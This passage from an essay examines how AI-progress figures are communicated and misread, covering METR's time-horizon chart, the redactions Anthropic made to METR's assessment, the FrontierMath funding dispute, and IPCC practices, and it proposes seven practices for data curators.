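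Few people who saw the earlier figures will have read any of this. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) appeared on 25 February, six days before the correction. It said that the latest results had moved the mood from "feverish to panicked" and that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. The second claim was a much bigger error than 20%, and no change to METR's software could fix it.

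In a note on how it communicates, METR (2025) wrote that many people had taken the time-horizon paper to be about all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post. When METR published its trial of AI coding tools, it expected people to share the main chart by itself, so it put the number of developers, their experience and the size of their projects in the chart's title and subtitle.

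METR's later list of misreadings also sets out what its author still believes. According to METR, the doubling time and the projected date of a one-month horizon mattered most, not the horizon of any particular model. In May 2026 METR stopped highlighting exact figures above 16 hours and put the warning on the chart.

AI Impacts has released a long FAQ and anonymised survey data, which lets others do recalculations like Adamczewski's. In the FAQ, AI Impacts partly blames the terseness of its 2022 post for the misunderstandings that followed. The admission is fair, but it came more than two years after the "half of AI researchers" claim appeared in the *New York Times*.

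### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

A curator that needs a company's private data may have to let the company decide what readers see. For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

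Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. At the top of the assessment, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could speed up other AI development. A table further down lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. In its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR had no right to disclose its findings.

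METR includes similar statements in its other reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, says that apart from cases noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was redacted. Because METR makes such a statement each time, readers can tell that the November assessment was unusual.

Several accounts of the assessment repeated the disclosure. Bot Mutiny put it in a headline, and Newsroom America called the study "heavily redacted". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that METR saw no bottlenecks to further acceleration, and added that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Three examples don't prove much, but they suggest that people are more likely to repeat one blunt sentence at the top of a report than a long section on limitations.

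The estimate itself lost more detail when AP summarised it as Anthropic developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and only on well-specified tasks.

Readers who are told that evidence is missing still can't judge it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and find out which evaluators are good.

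The November assessment fell well short of this. Its main public measurement showed Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9. METR had seen evidence that might narrow this range, but outsiders can't tell whether METR interpreted it correctly.

Refusing such terms would probably have left METR with much less to report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company gives evaluators access because some of its information, such as details of computing power and training, is too sensitive to publish. The access doesn't seem to have made METR deferential. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's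 July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A second evaluator would help more than a fuller list of redactions. Anthropic is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. If one of them examined the same hidden evidence and reached its own estimate before seeing METR's, the public would learn something about METR's judgement without seeing the evidence.

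### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI had more trouble over access because it disclosed the terms late. It released its FrontierMath math benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored about 2%. That day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark. Earlier versions hadn't mentioned that support, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems said they hadn't known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

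The arrangement became a public dispute in January 2025, after a post on LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them. But when Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. The gap could have innocent explanations, since OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a different selection of problems, but people who had just learned about the funding had little reason to assume them.

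Epoch afterwards disclosed who owned the problems and who could see them, and withheld the solutions to about 50 from OpenAI. When it added a harder set of 48 problems in 2025, it withheld 20 of the problems themselves, so that outsiders could check for cheating. In January 2026 Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 hidden problems and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had trained on the visible problems, one would expect the model to do better on those, unless the hidden ones were much easier.

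In October 2026 Epoch announced an initiative to audit AI benchmarks. Its experience with FrontierMath should be useful. But Epoch also builds its own benchmarks and has taken commissions from a company whose models it ranks, so someone else should audit FrontierMath.

### What climate scientists learned

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has dealt with similar problems for longer. It gives fixed meanings to words about probability: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The International AI Safety Report used "reliably" for what AI agents could do about 80% of the time. On the IPCC's scale, that success rate is "likely", which is a more modest word.

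The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. This scale would suit the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts could express high confidence that the median answer was 5%, but low confidence that 5% is close to the true risk.

Defining probability terms didn't ensure that readers understood them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people took the IPCC's terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

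The disputed "hockey stick" chart showed past temperatures in the northern hemisphere, which Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes estimated in 1998 and 1999 from tree rings, ice cores and other natural records. The line was fairly flat for most of a thousand years and rose steeply in the twentieth century. The IPCC put the chart in the summary of its 2001 report, with a grey band showing the uncertainty. A related chart on the cover of a World Meteorological Organization brochure had no band, and no note that it joined thermometer readings to the older estimates. A British inquiry in 2010 called the brochure's chart misleading.

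The grey band didn't prevent a fight over the IPCC's version. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick criticised the data and the statistical method, and members of the US Congress demanded the researchers' records. In 2006 a National Research Council panel had high confidence that recent decades were the warmest in 400 years. It found it plausible that they were the warmest in a thousand years, but had little confidence in conclusions about single decades or years that far back. Reconstructions by other teams, which used different records and methods and showed broadly the same shape, did most to settle the scientific question. The IPCC's 2007 report showed about a dozen of these reconstructions together.

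METR's chart has had several reanalyses of the same tasks, but no such set of rivals.

The IPCC was slower to learn how to handle errors. Its 2007 report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date that came from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a magazine article. The IPCC expressed regret in 2010 and in 2011 adopted a formal procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest. AI curators could copy both with little effort.

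Curators of AI data can't copy the rest of the IPCC's process as easily. IPCC reports take years, and governments approve the summaries line by line. On that schedule, METR's figures would be obsolete by the time they were published. A test of AI can also run out of hard tasks within months, whereas past temperatures stay the same while scientists argue about them.

### Seven practices

Each of these would have prevented or reduced a mistake that somebody made with one of the AI figures.

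- Put the error range inside the image. Epoch's ranges stayed behind in its documentation when Stanford HAI reprinted the compute estimates, although bars for them would fit easily on the chart.
- Write the sentence that journalists will quote. METR tries to provide an accurate description at every length, because other people will otherwise write the short one with less care. For the original chart it could be: "Between 2019 and 2024, the length of software tasks that leading AI models complete half the time doubled about every seven months, measured by how long human experts take." That is 29 words, and it leaves no room for "AI is getting twice as good".
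- Announce a survey result in the words of the question. It's hard to ask journalists to keep a phrase that the curator dropped, as AI Impacts did with disempowerment in the body of its 2022 post.
- Publish corrections where the original spread. A line in a change log reaches people who already check the change log. METR could also post the old and new figures together on social media and write to outlets that had reported the old ones. Epoch could do the same for republishers such as Our World in Data, whose note about accuracy is out of date.
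- Disclose funders and access terms beside the result. OpenAI's role in FrontierMath would have caused much less suspicion if Epoch had disclosed it in November 2024. METR says on its home page that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Readers would find this more useful next to each result, with the approximate value of the tokens.
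- State in advance when a measure will be retired. METR could have promised to stop giving a single figure once the confidence interval extended past its longest task, which takes about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval reached 66 hours, would have triggered the rule in February 2026, eleven weeks before METR added its warning. METR could still have published the number of long tasks the model solved, which Cotra found more informative than the 12-hour estimate. Metaculus could set a similar rule for replacing a question when nobody bothers to test its last condition.
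- Support rival measurements. Nguyen and Fithian could improve on METR's curve because METR had released its data. They recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that show how well the method fits, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues has an appendix on diagnostics. A second set of tasks, built and timed by another group, would be a better test. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to help pay for one without controlling the results.

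These practices have drawbacks. Error bars clutter a chart, and a retirement rule could leave the public without a number just when AI is improving fastest. Supporting a rival means paying someone who may prove the curator wrong.

### Whether to correct allies as firmly as critics

In its FAQ, AI Impacts mostly answers people who thought the survey was too small, too biased or too alarming. Those objections were often mistaken, and AI Impacts was right to reply. But the most widely read errors came from Harari, Harris, Tegmark and others who cited the survey approvingly, and the FAQ contains much less about those errors.

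There is a case for this imbalance. A curator has limited time, and a false claim that the data are worthless can do more damage than an exaggeration by someone who accepts them. As Kuran and Sunstein pointed out, campaigners can also draw attention to a danger that deserves it. If a 5% median is alarming enough to justify action, a curator might think it pedantic to complain that somebody wrote 10%.

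When a campaigner exaggerates a survey's results, critics eventually notice, and then they distrust the survey as well as the campaigner. Correcting only hostile errors is also a kind of citation bias, because the errors that remain all point in one direction. Curators should choose what to correct by how large the error is and how many people saw it. By that standard, the *New York Times* essay deserved a public correction from AI Impacts sooner than any sceptic's blog post did.

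METR has some practice at correcting people who overstate its role. When people described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits, it said that it hadn't audited either model and wasn't providing meaningful oversight. The correction probably lost it some prestige, but it makes METR's later assessments easier to believe.

### Whether simpler charts inform or mislead

METR's chart became famous partly because anyone can see that the line goes up. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said the benchmark introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. A chart with splines, several confidence intervals and a separate line for each kind of task would have been more accurate, but fewer people would have looked at it. Many of the people who skipped it might have known nothing about the trend, or learned about it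 from someone who cared less about getting it right.

However, people who saw the chart often learned something false from it. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a post in AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, found that none of the tweets it examined raised the possibility that a trend in software tasks might not apply elsewhere. Derek Thompson, a journalist, later wrote a list of myths about the chart after talking to METR's staff, but most of the explanation is only available to paying subscribers, while the chart is free for anyone to see.

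Small design choices also affect what people conclude. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the main chart from METR's Anthropic assessment without its trend lines, because they thought the original framed the data too strongly. Readers could then see the same points as a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a milder acceleration. dprkay didn't accuse METR of anything improper, and METR had given reasons for rejecting a jump as the whole explanation. But readers who see a line through the points are less likely to think of other explanations.

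Nobody seems to have tested which version of METR's chart people understand best. A curator could do this fairly easily by showing a few hundred people randomly assigned versions and asking each person what the chart measures, much as Budescu's group tested the IPCC's wording. AI Impacts already tests its survey questions by having people think aloud while they answer, and it could test its headlines the same way. Until someone runs such a test, the safest choice is a simple chart with the unit, the kind of task and the error range printed on it, because it is easier to ignore a footnote than to crop out a subtitle.

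### Who is responsible for a misreading

Critics of how people use METR's chart often don't blame METR. *How to game the METR plot* says it isn't criticising METR, and objects to what others infer from the chart. Some of those inferences are far from anything METR wrote. The Star reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, which the chart doesn't measure. Executives have staff who can read an FAQ, so it would be strange to hold a nonprofit responsible for their plans.

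Holding curators responsible for every conclusion readers draw could also make them less honest. METR considered playing down the slowdown in its coding trial because it worried that people would conclude that AI tools were useless. It thought "Developers Overestimate Speedup" was the better-supported message, but it put the slowdown in the title anyway. Playing down the slowdown would have relied on METR being right about what people ought to conclude, and would have hidden a real result that fit poorly with its own chart.

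A curator has some responsibility for a misreading that it can predict and easily prevent. The first question in METR's FAQ is whether "time horizon" means how long an AI can work by itself. If the misreading is common enough to be addressed first, the name is part of the problem. "Human task length at 50% success" is clumsier but much harder to misread. Changing the name now would confuse the investors, forecasters and companies that already use it, so METR may have to keep it, but METR could at least print the longer phrase on the chart's vertical axis.
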